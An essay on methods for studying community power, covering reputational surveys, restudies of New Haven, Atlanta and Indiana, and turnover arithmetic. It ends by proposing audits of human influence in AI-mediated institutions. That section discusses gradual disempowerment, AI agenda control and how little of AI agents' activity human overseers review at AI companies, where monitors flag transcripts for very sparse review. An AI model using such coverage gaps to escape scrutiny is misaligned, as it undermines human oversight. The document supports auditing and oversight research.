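Researchers in other countries adopted Terry Clark's Fiscal Austerity and Urban Innovation project, the survey of American mayors, finance chairs and chief administrators. These officials reported what each local group wanted and rated its activity and impact (Clark 2006, *United States Fiscal Austerity and Urban Innovation Project, 1983-1984*). Researchers can therefore look for groups that got what they wanted without being active. The officials also reported how much professional staff mattered in financial decisions compared with elected officials.

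Equivalent respondents were hard to find abroad. In the Netherlands, the Crown appoints mayors, and in France many mayors also sat in the national parliament until a ban took effect in 2017. Before then, a French mayor might have got money for the city through contacts in Paris that few American mayors could match. Mayors who all rate their own impact as high may therefore be describing quite different kinds of influence. The other two respondents, the finance chair and the chief administrator, provide some check, but their duties also vary between countries.

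European political scientists later surveyed mayors on a similar scale, starting in 2003–04 with municipalities of more than 10,000 inhabitants in 17 countries. A second round about ten years later covered 29 countries. The results appear in two books on the European mayor, published in 2006 and 2018. The mayors rated how much influence various people and groups had over the local authority. The researchers also classified countries by how strong the mayor's formal position was and by whether residents or the council elected the mayor, so they could compare mayors with similar powers.

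Andreas Ladner, Nicolas Keuffer and Harald Baldersheim developed the Local Autonomy Index to measure how much local authorities are free to decide, which mayors' ratings alone can't show. For its first version, experts coded 39 European countries for each year from 1990 to 2014. The index has 11 components, including the range of local tasks, real discretion over them, the power to tax and borrow, and the extent of supervision by higher levels of government. A later version covers 57 countries up to 2020.

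A researcher can use the index to check whether mayors rate local businesses as more influential where local government has more autonomy. Surveying more mayors in the same 29 countries helps little, because there are still only 29 autonomy scores. With that number, a correlation between autonomy and the average rating must reach about 0.37 to be significant at the 5% level. The country scores also hide differences between municipalities, since a large city may have powers or expertise that a village lacks.

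### What local informants know when the capital decides

Valeri Ledyaev and Alla Chirikova studied small Russian towns in the 2010s, using long interviews with officials, council members, businesspeople and others. They found that heads of the local executive were usually the strongest actors inside the town, ahead of councils and businesses. But regional governors could influence who held the top local posts and how much money a town received. How freely a head could act depended on their relations with the governor and with local business. Researchers using a reputational survey limited to the town would probably have ranked the head of the executive first but learned little about why.

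Local informants can still report whom residents petition, who carries out an order, who can delay it and who gets exceptions. In Juárez, D'Antonio saw lines of people outside one government office three or four times a week, which is direct evidence of where residents thought help was available. Informants may also know who has access to higher officials. Erickson's questionnaire asked who would be the best person to contact officials in the state capital if they were about to make a decision affecting a local hospital. This question is worth copying because it identifies a go-between who may hold no local office.

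Local informants are much less reliable about what happened inside the ministry or the governor's office. A local official may claim credit for a grant that every town received, or blame the ministry for a decision he requested. Researchers therefore also need interviews or documents from the higher level of government, at least for the most important decisions.

Researchers should also record where each final decision was made. Suppose ten local actors take part in each of two cities, but local people settle 16 of 20 major issues in one city and five of 20 in the other. A count of participants would treat the two cities as equally decentralized. Researchers should therefore report the share of issues decided locally alongside any score for how local power is distributed.

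That share can change. In *The Paradox of Local Empowerment*, Selee (2006) studied Tijuana and two other Mexican cities and found that decentralization had significantly increased municipalities' authority and autonomy but had not necessarily made their governments more responsive. If the mayor received more votes in a new survey in Tijuana than in the 1950s survey, this might be because the office had become more powerful, even if the mayor had no more personal influence.

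## Returning to the same city decades later

A restudy examines a city again to detect change. Its results could differ from the first study's because the city has changed or because the method has, so the researcher has to repeat enough of the original procedure to rule out the method as the cause. Few researchers have tried this. David Booth and Charles Adrian published an early replication in 1962, and the best-known later ones are of a small Indiana city and Atlanta.

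### What has to stay the same

A restudy needs the same boundary, questions and cut-off as the original, but each can mean something different once the city has changed. Domhoff reports in *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?* that New Haven's population stayed at about 162,000 from 1920 to 1960, then fell to 123,600 by 2000. Most of the city's social and business leaders already lived in the suburbs when Dahl studied it. In a supplement, Domhoff counts 416 people in the city's business network in 1959, of whom 97 lived in other cities, such as Hartford and New York.

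A researcher who returned and counted only residents of the city proper might conclude that business leaders had withdrawn, when some had only moved to the suburbs. Including the whole metropolitan area would keep them on the list, but also add suburban mayors and school boards that Dahl never considered. A practical solution is to build both lists. If business leaders disappear from the city list but not from the metropolitan one, they have probably moved.

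Hunter's question about the two most important issues in the city can be reused in any decade because it doesn't mention a particular program or organization, but indicators taken from records can go out of date without anyone noticing. Domhoff identified New Haven's upper class in the 1950s by membership in three private clubs, which excluded Jews and admitted few Italian Americans. Such clubs slowly began to open up in the 1960s and 1970s, so the same rule applied to the same clubs in 1990 would pick out a different sort of person.

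Cut-offs have a similar problem. Suppose a researcher looking for people who link a city's organizations counts anyone with at least four leading posts. The city has 2,000 such posts and 5,000 adults who might fill them. If chance alone filled the posts, about four people would hold four or more. If the number of posts doubled and the number of adults stayed the same, chance would produce about 45 such people, and the city would seem to have gained many new coordinators. Raising the cut-off to five posts would reduce that number to about seven. It is safer to compare each year's count with what chance would produce than to rely on a fixed cut-off.

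### How many leaders should still be there?

People die, retire and move away, so two lists made decades apart will differ even if nothing about the city's power structure has changed. If a share q of the leaders leaves each year,

share remaining after t years = (1 − q)ᵗ

| Leaders leaving each year | After 6 years | After 12 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 83% | 69% | 54% |
| 5% | 74% | 54% | 36% |
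| 10% | 53% | 28% | 12% |
| 15% | 38% | 14% | 4% |

If 5% of leaders leave each year, only about 36% remain after 20 years. Survey errors lower the overlap further. If repeating the survey immediately would recover only 80% of the names, the expected overlap after 20 years is 0.8 × 36%, or 29%. An overlap of 30% is therefore no evidence that power has changed hands beyond ordinary turnover.

Actual turnover rates vary a lot. In Providence, three of ten reputed Black leaders still had that reputation ten years later, which implies that about 11% left each year. In Atlanta, Jennings's list included 23 of Hunter's top 27 leaders several years later, though the list was longer, so they were more likely to appear on it.

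The formula also assumes that every leader is equally likely to leave. If half the leaders leave at 2% a year and the other half at 10%, 39% remain after 20 years, compared with 29% if everyone left at the average rate of 6%. This matters in a city where bankers stay for decades while elections regularly replace politicians.

Nix, Dressel and Bates (1977), in *Changing Leaders and Leadership Structure*, distinguish turnover of leaders from change in leadership structure, which they describe by how pluralistic and how factional the leadership is. They expect structure to change more slowly than the individual leaders do. In the rural county they followed, individual leaders turned over rapidly within six years. They thought this happened largely because people gained influence when they took posts in local groups and lost it when they left. This is plausible, since if every club president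 serves for two years, there will be three sets of presidents in six years, and the presidents could still matter as much as before.

Their data also suggested that power becomes more dispersed as a community's division of labor grows. However, the data covered only one county, and they acknowledged that they couldn't test their model with the same data they had used to develop it.

To test whether influence comes from the posts people hold, a researcher can take everyone who dropped off the first list and check whether their successors in the same posts are on the second. Suppose 20 of 30 leaders have dropped off. If 16 of their successors are on the new list, the posts probably gave people their influence. If only two are, either influence belonged to the individuals or it has moved to other organizations.

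### The same structure with different people in Indiana

Robert Perrucci and Marc Pilisuk's 1970 article *Leaders and Ruling Elites* looked for the basis of community power in the ties between organizations. It focused on people who held high posts in several organizations at once, because such people can draw on the resources of each one. Lewis repeated the study twelve years later.

By then the pool of organizations and leaders had more than doubled. A small group of leaders still linked organizations, and within it was an even smaller, very close group who did business together, met socially and held similar values. But they were different people from those in the first study, and the organizations they represented had changed somewhat. Lewis concluded that the overall structure had persisted.

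Ordinary turnover seems too slow to explain such a complete change of names. Suppose the inner group had ten members. If 5% of leaders left each year, the chance that all ten would be gone after twelve years is about one in 2,400. At 15% a year, it is about one in five. So either people passed through the inner group quickly, or something displaced the earlier group as a whole during those twelve years. Lists from two dates can't distinguish these explanations, but a list for every second or third year could. Researchers can often reconstruct such lists from old directories and annual reports.

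The existence of a linking group in both years is weak evidence of a persistent structure, because a few people will hold several posts by chance in any city with enough organizations. The close ties among its members are better evidence, since random appointments wouldn't produce a group of friends.

Whether the structure stayed the same depends on what "structure" includes. In the second study, a small, close group of leaders still linked many organizations, but these linking leaders came from private business much more often than their predecessors did. If "structure" includes the balance between business and other interests, it changed a good deal.

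Lewis also found that economic resources were important for general influence in the community but didn't help people move up to higher levels of leadership. Lewis saw signs among the leaders who were gaining influence that control from outside the city might be stronger ten years later. A third study could have tested that prediction, so anyone doing a restudy has good reason to write down what they expect the next one to find.

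### Hunter in Atlanta, twenty years on

In *Community Power Succession*, Hunter (1980) returned to the city of his famous earlier study and compared its old circle of top leaders with the new one. He paid particular attention to Black leaders and white real-estate developers.

In 1970 he asked the leaders the same question about major issues that he had asked in 1950. In Domhoff's account, they were still mainly interested in physical growth, but now they talked about a rapid transit system, a new airport, and a downtown sports and convention center. As in 1950, Black leaders had different priorities and put housing among their top concerns, along with employment.

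The places where leaders met had changed more. The Atlanta Forum, which had both Black and white members, had replaced the private discussion clubs of 1950. *Business Week* called the Forum the city's "informal power center" in 1973.

Repeating the question makes the comparison of agendas fairly convincing. The comparison is weaker evidence about who had power, because a researcher who interviews prominent businessmen in both years will hear about airports and convention centers each time, whether or not those men still get their way. Hunter was also checking his own thesis, so a second researcher who did not know the first results would have been useful.

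The political scientist Clarence Stone studied the city's urban renewal program from 1950 to 1970, and later extended the study into the 1980s in *Regime Politics* (1989). Domhoff reads the book as showing that the same power structure was still in place, but it is best known for its account of deals between white and Black leaders. If business had to make such deals to get its projects approved, that is an important difference from 1950, even if the projects resemble the earlier ones. The two descriptions are compatible, since Domhoff's is about what the coalition wanted and the account of the deals is about whose agreement it needed.

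In *Now and Then*, Stone (2015) considers how Atlanta's political economy had changed since *Regime Politics*. The essay is a reflection by someone who knows the city well, and it doesn't replace new fieldwork.

### Domhoff's second look at New Haven

In New Haven, Domhoff reexamined the 1940s and 1950s rather than the city as it had become. Dahl let him use the transcripts of the original interviews, and Domhoff added his own interviews and archival research in the 1970s and 1990s. He published *Who Really Rules?* in 1978.

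The first disagreement is about whether business leaders belonged to the upper class. Dahl listed 231 social notables, defined as families that attended a debutante ball, and 238 economic notables. Only 24 people were on both lists. Domhoff instead used membership in the three clubs, which gave about 1,350 families, and found that 43% of Dahl's economic notables belonged to at least one club.

Dahl's and Domhoff's results are more similar than they appear. By Domhoff's estimate, the club families were about 0.8% of the county's population, so economic notables were roughly 54 times as likely to be in the clubs as residents in general. Dahl's much shorter list would be about 0.14% of the population and included 10% of the economic notables, so they were about 70 times as likely to be on it as residents in general. Dahl stressed that the overlap was small and Domhoff stressed that it was far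 above chance, but each description applies to both lists.

Domhoff also thought Dahl had counted the wrong businesspeople. He mapped shared directorships among the larger firms and found a network that included 54 of the 60 companies with at least $1 million in assets. (Domhoff's supplement gives the total as 69.) Of the 139 people on Dahl's list who were also in this network, 70%, or about 97, were in a club. On the full list, 43%, or about 102, were in a club, so only about five of the other 99 people were members. Most of the increase from 43% to 70% therefore comes from leaving out people such as car dealers, motel owners and directors of very small banks.

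### Schools and urban renewal

Dahl had found that economic notables played no part in the eight school decisions he followed. Domhoff replies that they had no reason to take part. Most lived in the suburbs or used private schools, and they were mainly interested in what the city schools cost. A Board of Finance, made up overwhelmingly of businessmen, prepared budget estimates that the aldermen could cut but not increase, and recommended a tax rate that they could raise but not lower. This shows how a decisional study can overlook the people who set the limits. But the mayor appointed the board, so Domhoff goes too far in saying that business had a "hammerlock" on the schools.

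Urban renewal is the more important case, because Dahl credited it mainly to Mayor Lee. Domhoff's archives contain plans much older than Lee's administration. In 1943, a planner working for the city proposed that the Oak Street neighborhood, between Yale and the hospital, go to institutions. A 1944 report by an architect whose clients included Yale and the hospital recommended removing the housing there. In 1950, a Yale committee under Prescott Bush, soon to be a US senator, asked for more student housing. The first renewal project, approved in 1955, largely followed these recommendations.

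Some of the best evidence comes from Dahl's own transcripts. Yale's president told him that the Oak Street project would have died without Yale's offer to buy land, because federal rules required a private bidder. A city official said that the downtown project stretched the federal guidelines and that they had to pressure Bush to get it approved. Edward Logue, Lee's development administrator, recalled leaders of the city's largest bank telling him they were interested only if the city did the downtown project right. Dahl's book describes Logue drawing the project's boundaries himself, late one night.

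The order of events is more complicated here than in Dahl's example of the company president and the head of sales. Lee's office initiated the project, and the city brought the bank a modest plan. The bank asked for a bigger one, which the city drew up, so neither Lee nor the bank was the project's sole author.

On this evidence, Dahl did underrate Yale and the business leaders. Domhoff's conclusion that they "ruled" while Lee merely "governed" is harder to accept. They had wanted renewal since the early 1940s without getting it. An early private scheme for the downtown collapsed because some businessmen held out for high prices, and Domhoff grants that most of the top leaders ended up on the sidelines while Lee, his aides and Bush did the essential coordinating. He plausibly attributes the long delay mainly to federal law, which changed in 1954, and to decisions by the state's courts and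 highway officials, but the federal law changed for cities across the country.

By 1972 New Haven had received $1,018 in renewal grants per resident, much more than other cities such as Newark ($453) and Boston ($409). Dahl credited the skill of Lee and his staff, while Domhoff credits Yale and its link to Bush. The timing of the grants could partly test these explanations, because Bush left the Senate in 1963 and Lee remained mayor until the end of the decade. If most of New Haven's advantage came after 1963, Domhoff would need another explanation. Bush also represented all of Connecticut, so it would help to compare New Haven with the state's other cities.

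### The replies

Dahl reviewed Domhoff's book in 1979, and Polsby responded to it in a new edition of his own book in 1980. Domhoff says Dahl accused him of excluding Jews and Italian Americans from the elite. He replies that the clubs excluded them and that he was only reporting this.

That is a fair defense of his motives, but it leaves a question about the measure. If club membership defines the upper class, a rich Jewish businessman counts as an outsider however much influence he has. The measure can show that the central business leaders formed a closed social group, but not whether the people they shut out had another kind of power.

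In 2003, the Yale political scientist Douglas Rae took a middle position. According to Domhoff, Rae deplored what renewal had done to poor neighborhoods but still thought Dahl was right about how the program came about. The two judgements don't conflict, because knowing who lost their homes doesn't tell us who decided on the program.

### Reanalysis and restudy answer different questions

Researchers do a reanalysis to check whether the first study was right about its own period, and a restudy to find out what has happened since. They can easily confuse the two when they calculate change. If the first study found that business leaders had a decisive part in 20% of major decisions, and a restudy fifty years later finds 50%, business seems to have gained a lot. But if a reanalysis then shows that the original figure should have been 50%, there was no change. Anyone restudying New Haven today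 would have to choose between Dahl's baseline and Domhoff's, or report both.

Documents that were unavailable to the original study may be available for a reanalysis. Domhoff thinks decisional studies are rarely possible without such documents, because ambitious officials exaggerate their own role and even honest people forget. He warns that informants can agree and still be wrong. By 1957, magazines had been praising Lee's program, and everyone may have come to remember it the same way.

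The warning also applies to his own interviews, which took place in the 1970s and later and covered events going back to 1940. Archives have a different bias, because they favor groups that kept records. The Chamber of Commerce's minutes show its interest in renewal, but the tenants of Oak Street had no one to keep minutes for them. A reanalyst also knows the outcome and can search hundreds of pages of transcripts for passages that fit a particular interpretation. Publishing the transcripts, with names removed where necessary, would let skeptical readers look for contrary evidence.

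### When the old leadership groups disappear

Other cities also had private groups like those Hunter described in Atlanta. Domhoff mentions the Committee of 25 in Los Angeles and the Monday Morning Group in Riverside, California, but says that few such small groups still seem to dominate cities. That fits the decline in chief executives' civic work that Brookings reported in 2006.

Domhoff denies that this makes the growth-coalition theory out of date. Landowners could still want growth and get it without a lunch club, for instance through developers who deal directly with city hall. But researchers then need evidence from current decisions to support the theory, because now that the clubs are gone, they have lost one of the signs they used to rely on.

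New organizations can also take over the role of old ones. In New Haven, neighborhood candidates backed by the union UNITE HERE came to dominate the 30-member Board of Aldermen in early 2012. Yale later agreed to provide most of the money for a program that trains residents for local jobs. A restudy limited to the successors of the 1959 bank directors would miss these changes.

### Checks on whether the city really changed

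Several checks help to separate a change in the city from a change in the instrument:

- Use the old and new instruments in the same year. Suppose business leaders were 60% of the original list and are 45% of the new one, but the old instrument, used again now, gives 55%. Only five of the 15 points are then a change in the city.
- Apply one rule to records from every period, as Clelland did in Lansing when partly repeating Schulze's historical study. This works for posts and directorships but not for reputations, since nobody can survey the informants of 1920.
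- Find out why each person left the list. A death says little about power, while an election defeat, like that of the El Paso judge whom Erickson counted as retired, may say a lot.
- Have someone classify the leaders and disputes from both studies without knowing which study each came from. Names and dates will sometimes give the period away, so this is only a partial safeguard.
- Return to a second city at the same time. If business leaders fell from 60% to 45% of the list in one city and from 58% to 46% in the other, the cause is probably something national, or a fault that both surveys share.

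The first check is the most valuable, but it is also the most likely to become impossible, because it requires the original questionnaire, the instructions to interviewers and the rule for choosing informants, and a published book seldom prints all three. A researcher who expects the city to be studied again should archive them, together with the full list of names and the number of nominations each person received.

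## Designing an audit of human influence over AI-mediated institutions

Researchers use city studies to look for influential people and organizations. Some researchers now want to know how much influence people keep in AI-mediated institutions, which are organizations where AI systems prepare, filter or make a substantial share of decisions.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues give the best-known version of the worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), arguing that people could gradually lose influence over society without any AI system seizing control. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, audiences, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to people. Losses in one area can also cause losses in another, for example if firms that profit from automation use the money to lobby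 for laws that favor it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

They suggest different measures for each area. The economic ones include labor's share of national income and the share of corporate assets under AI control. The cultural ones include how much widely consumed content AI systems produce and how much of people's social contact is with AI. In politics, they would track the complexity of legislation and the role of AI systems in courts, policy-making and administration. Most of these measures are proxies, because they track what AI systems do, and any loss of human influence has to be inferred from that.

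Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such scenarios are too deterministic. They include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, and depict a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organize and fight over it, so that trends may branch or reverse. There is already some evidence of this. Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that some American states have held back from using algorithms in child protection because of concerns about bias.

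This is a good objection to treating the slide as the default, but opposition can lose or come too late. An audit can help by recording when institutions limit, replace or switch off AI systems, as well as when they adopt them.

### Counting decisive coalitions

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the research organization RAND, makes the most precise proposal for measuring the loss of human influence. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome whatever everyone else wants, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. The paper's three metrics are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership.

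A five-person panel that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, because any three members form one. In a second version of the panel, AI systems that vote replace two of the people.

| Minimal coalition | Five people | Three people and two AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 10 | 1 |
| Two people and one AI system | 0 | 6 |
| One person and two AI systems | 0 | 3 |

The smallest winning coalition still has three members, but only one of the ten such coalitions is entirely human, and the average number of people in them falls from 3 to 1.8. The AI systems can't win without at least one person, and the three people can still win if they all agree.

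The count leaves out how the members vote, so the table of coalitions is the same whether they vote independently or together. Suppose everyone votes yes or no at random. If all five vote independently, each person's vote decides the result 37.5% of the time. If the two AI systems run on the same model and always vote alike, that falls to 25%, and the pair decides the result 75% of the time.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three pathways by which people lose influence:

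- *Human disenfranchisement* means that fewer people take part. If two of the five people left and nobody replaced them, any two of the remaining three could decide. Every coalition would still be human, but smaller.
- *AI enfranchisement* means that AI systems gain decision-making power, as in the table.
- *Agenda control* means that AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. If an AI system chose three proposals out of 20 for five people to vote on, all ten coalitions would still be human.

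In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That alone doesn't show that people have lost control. A jury that must be unanimous also has only one minimal decisive coalition, made up of all the jurors. Researchers therefore also need to know who is in the model's coalition.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest pathway, because people won't know about the options an AI system leaves out. He suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task one system handles. He cares more about trends than levels, because thousands of reasonable decisions to delegate can add up to no person really deciding anything. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models might affect human decision-making.

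### Adoption and lost influence

The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to collect indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and the state. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, such as users adopting distorted beliefs. It finds gradual increases in several of these signs, although severe cases are still rare. These results concern individual users, who can become dependent on a chatbot without any change in who runs institutions such as the local benefits office.

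A high rate of AI use is weak evidence of lost human influence. The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who write all their code with AI may be more capable than before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An audit can test whether they could use these in practice.

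*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) requires, among other things, that a mathematical measure of power distinguish steering from luck. One well-known measure, POWER, does not, because it gives a high score to someone who receives large rewards whatever they do. Bachrach and Baratz made much the same complaint about measuring power in cities by counting wins.

The share of AI-assisted decisions should agree with direct studies of power before anyone treats it as a measure of lost influence. Hawley's ratio of managers to workers failed this test.

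### How often people change AI recommendations

Evidence from courts suggests that judges often ignore algorithms. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. In the first randomized field trial, with 1,891 cases, judges followed the tool's recommendation 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those in the control group. Grimon and Mills say the trial evaluated only one judge, which makes the 70% a poor guide to judges in general. Other studies also found frequent overrides, and in one the tool's influence declined over time.

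However, most of these tools are fairly simple statistical formulas. A judge can see that a formula ignores a defendant's remorse, but may find it harder to notice what a language model's fluent draft leaves out.

There is less evidence on language models in government. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, ran a trial with eight adjudicators in Colorado's unemployment insurance office. An AI system suggested topics to follow up and then drafted questions for claimants and employers. The adjudicators used the draft unedited 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely 1% of the time. Quality reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the edited drafts to those from the AI system alone, so the edits were substantive.

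The conditions were favorable, though, because the cases were historical, there was no backlog, and the adjudicators knew they were in a trial. The trial also gives some evidence that the system influenced the agenda, because the adjudicators consistently used topics it had suggested. Half of them said the system sometimes or often found topics they might have missed.

Grimon and Mills give the best reason not to rely on override rates alone. In their randomized trial, child protection teams could consult a risk score when deciding which families to investigate. The teams consulted it in at least 73% of decisions but did not follow it mechanically or investigate more of the children with high scores. Hospital admissions for injuries still fell by 21% among children in the group with access to the tool. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest the score drew workers' attention to other information,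 such as changes in a family's circumstances. The tool affected decisions, apparently for the better, in a way that a count of accepted recommendations would miss.

That result may be unusual. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The paper therefore proposes measuring how well reviewers perform rather than assuming that review helps.

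People at AI companies see very little of what AI agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. The monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, so people see at most about one in a million transcripts overall. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding agents' records went to further review.

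Reading a low percentage of transcripts could be enough for some purposes if people chose the cases well, but here AI monitors make the first selection. A random sample of unflagged transcripts would help to show what the monitors miss. But if people read 50 and found no problems, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. With 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, that would be millions of undetected problems a week.

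### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the AI system is wrong. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each overturn 50.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overturned | Correct recommendations overturned | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 40 | 10 | 5% |
| Random reviewer | 5 | 45 | 5% |

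The careful reviewer removes 40% of the errors, but the one who makes corrections at random creates more errors than they remove. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily good, and recommends also reading some of the cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it and others did worse.

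*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes testing reviewers by sending them examples they should flag. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends similar tests for software security, repeated to see whether reviewers become less vigilant. It also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's, and it argues that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate is not reviewing its output.

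An auditor needs to plant a fair number of errors to estimate how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 20 out of 50, the estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. The errors should vary in difficulty, because reviewers may catch a misplaced decimal point but miss a plausible misreading of the law. In a benefits office, the planted claims should belong to fictitious applicants so that nobody loses money.

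One objection to the proposal is that such tests concentrate on failures that are expected and easy to set up. Staff may notice an error and do nothing because they fear liability, or they may report it and the office may be slow to act. The auditor should therefore follow each planted error until someone corrects it, rather than stopping when a reviewer notices it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that overriding a system should not harm a person's career, which is difficult to ensure if managers judge staff by how many cases they finish.

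### One measure from each tradition

The audit design below is an untested inference from the city studies. It takes one question from each of the three main methods and a fourth from Bachrach and Baratz's work on issues that never reach a decision.

| Tradition | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Who may formally decide? | Legal authority, system permissions, contracts |
| Reputational | Whose word do insiders say counts? | Interviews with staff, advocates and suppliers |
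| Decisional | Who proposed, changed or stopped actual decisions? | Case logs, successive drafts, minutes |
| Agenda | Who supplies the options? | Queues, suggested questions, default settings |

The auditor should ask each question about both individual cases and the AI system itself. A caseworker may be free to reject any recommendation but have no say in whether the office uses the system. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, want people involved from a system's initial planning to its retirement. They note that frontline staff, who are well placed to see problems, usually have little authority over an agency's wider practices.

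For the positional measure, the auditor lists who can approve a claim, who can refuse one, who can change a threshold and who can suspend the system. If a panel makes the decision, the auditor can use RAND's coalition metrics.

Informants for the reputational measure should come from the groups that Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would involve in oversight: applicants and their advocates, agency staff, and the developers. The interviewer could ask whose judgement usually settles a disputed claim, and who could get the system changed. It is better not to show informants a list of names, since they might mention an AI system only because it is listed.

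The decisional measure should trace each decision back to the first proposal. If an AI system drafts a refusal and a supervisor signs it, counting only the signature overstates the supervisor's influence. The auditor should also find out who wrote the rule that the system applied.

For the agenda measure, the auditor looks for options that staff never saw. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the related point that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers, however competent the reviewers are. The auditor could remove a good option from the system's suggestions in some practice cases and see whether staff think of it themselves.

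### An invented benefits office

Benefits offices are a useful place to try this because they already use AI and their mistakes are costly. Michigan's health department has begun using an AI tool to help employees check food assistance cases before payment, according to Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A new federal law ties each state's share of the cost to its payment error rate, so Congress also has some influence over the office. Magesh and colleagues describe an earlier system, introduced by Michigan in 2013, that falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud.

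Suppose another state's office decides 10,000 claims a month. A contractor's AI system reads each application, suggests what further information to request, and recommends a decision. The results below are invented.

| Question | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Who may formally decide? | Caseworkers sign every decision, and only the deputy director can suspend the system |
| Whose word do insiders say counts? | Of 24 informants, 15 name a senior supervisor first, six the policy director, three the contractor's manager, and none the AI system |
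| Who proposed, changed or stopped decisions? | In 400 reconstructed claims, the final decision matched the AI recommendation in 380 and staff changed it in 20 |
| Who supplies the options? | In 360 of the 400 claims, staff requested only information that the system had suggested |

On the positional measure, people make 100% of the decisions. They change 5% of the system's recommendations and add their own questions in 10% of claims. These figures average 38%, which doesn't describe anything in the office. Reporting them separately shows that people have all the formal authority but seldom depart from what the system gives them.

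The 95% match doesn't mean that the AI system determined 95% of the decisions, because most claims may have an obvious answer. Dahl's definition of power, as a difference between two probabilities, suggests a better test. The office could hide the recommendation for another 400 randomly chosen claims and see how often staff reach the same result anyway. If they do so in 352 claims, or 88%, then

effect of the recommendation = 0.95 − 0.88 = 0.07

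The recommendation moved about 7% of decisions toward the system's answer (95% confidence interval, roughly 3% to 11%). That is much less than 95%, but still comes to about 700 claims a month.

The system's suggested questions may influence decisions more than its recommendations do. To test this, the auditor could ask experienced staff to write their own questions for 100 claims, send both sets, and compare the resulting decisions. If 12 of the 100 decisions differ, the questions have more influence than the recommendations, and the override rate does not measure most of the system's influence.

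Decisions about the system itself belong in a separate table. Suppose the office changed the system ten times in two years, and the contractor proposed six changes, the policy director four, and caseworkers none. Caseworkers would have some influence over individual claims but none over the rules that apply to all of them. The civil rights audit proposed in PA Times covers whether staff can override the system and have the training and support to do so, which concerns only their influence over individual claims.

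### What to expect and where to spend the money

The city studies suggest that these measures will often disagree. In the median community in Guseman and Hall's table, only half of the reputed leaders were also leaders in decisions. If an office's ten most reputed people and its ten most active in decisions shared four or five names, that would be ordinary and wouldn't by itself show that AI had displaced anyone. Comparing the results with records from before the office adopted the system would be more informative.

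Doing all of this everywhere would be too expensive. For a state with 40 offices, a reasonable plan would be to interview six informants in each, or 240 people, and reconstruct decisions fully in eight offices. The auditor should choose the eight at random from groups of large and small offices, because offices that volunteer may be the best run. Case logs make some of the work cheaper than it was in Syracuse or New Haven, though an auditor can't tell from a log whether a caseworker agreed with a recommendation or was just in a hurry.

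With eight offices, the correlation between informants' ratings and the fuller study would have to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The subsample can therefore reveal informants who are badly wrong, but it can't establish that their ratings are accurate. It is also too small to test whether adoption figures track lost influence, which would require closer to 30 offices.

The auditor should repeat the same questions every year, since Boudreaux and Kulveit's group both worry about gradual change. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend checking whether an organization could restore human decision-making. An office could test this each year by having staff process a few hundred claims without the system and recording their speed and errors. If staff get slower or make more errors each year, the office's right to switch the system off is becoming harder to use.

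### Where the comparison with cities breaks down

An AI system holds no office, so a positional list will leave it out, however much it does. The five-member panel with two AI votes is a convenient example, but the system in the benefits office has no vote and works entirely through suggestions. Listing a system's permissions and who granted each one partly makes up for its omission from the positional list.

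An AI system may also have no reputation for power. People in Atlanta could say that a banker was powerful, but staff may think of an AI system as office equipment and name the manager who talks about it. A low number of mentions is therefore much weaker evidence that an AI system lacks influence than that a person does. Conversely, staff may blame "the system" for a rule that the policy director wrote. Interviewers could ask separately what staff rely on and whom they defer to.

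The Syracuse researchers could follow 39 decisions, each important enough for people to remember, but the invented office makes 10,000 small ones a month. A bias in an AI system can also affect every office that uses it, not just one caseworker's caseload. An auditor who counts the system as a separate actor in each of 40 offices would make power look dispersed when it is unusually concentrated.

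An AI-mediated institution may concentrate power in a few people. If the policy director lowers the risk score that triggers an automatic fraud check, and 600 more families are investigated each month, the director has gained influence through the system. Frontline staff may have lost influence, as they would if a new manager took over their decisions. An audit that compares only "humans" with "AI" would miss this shift from many people to a few.

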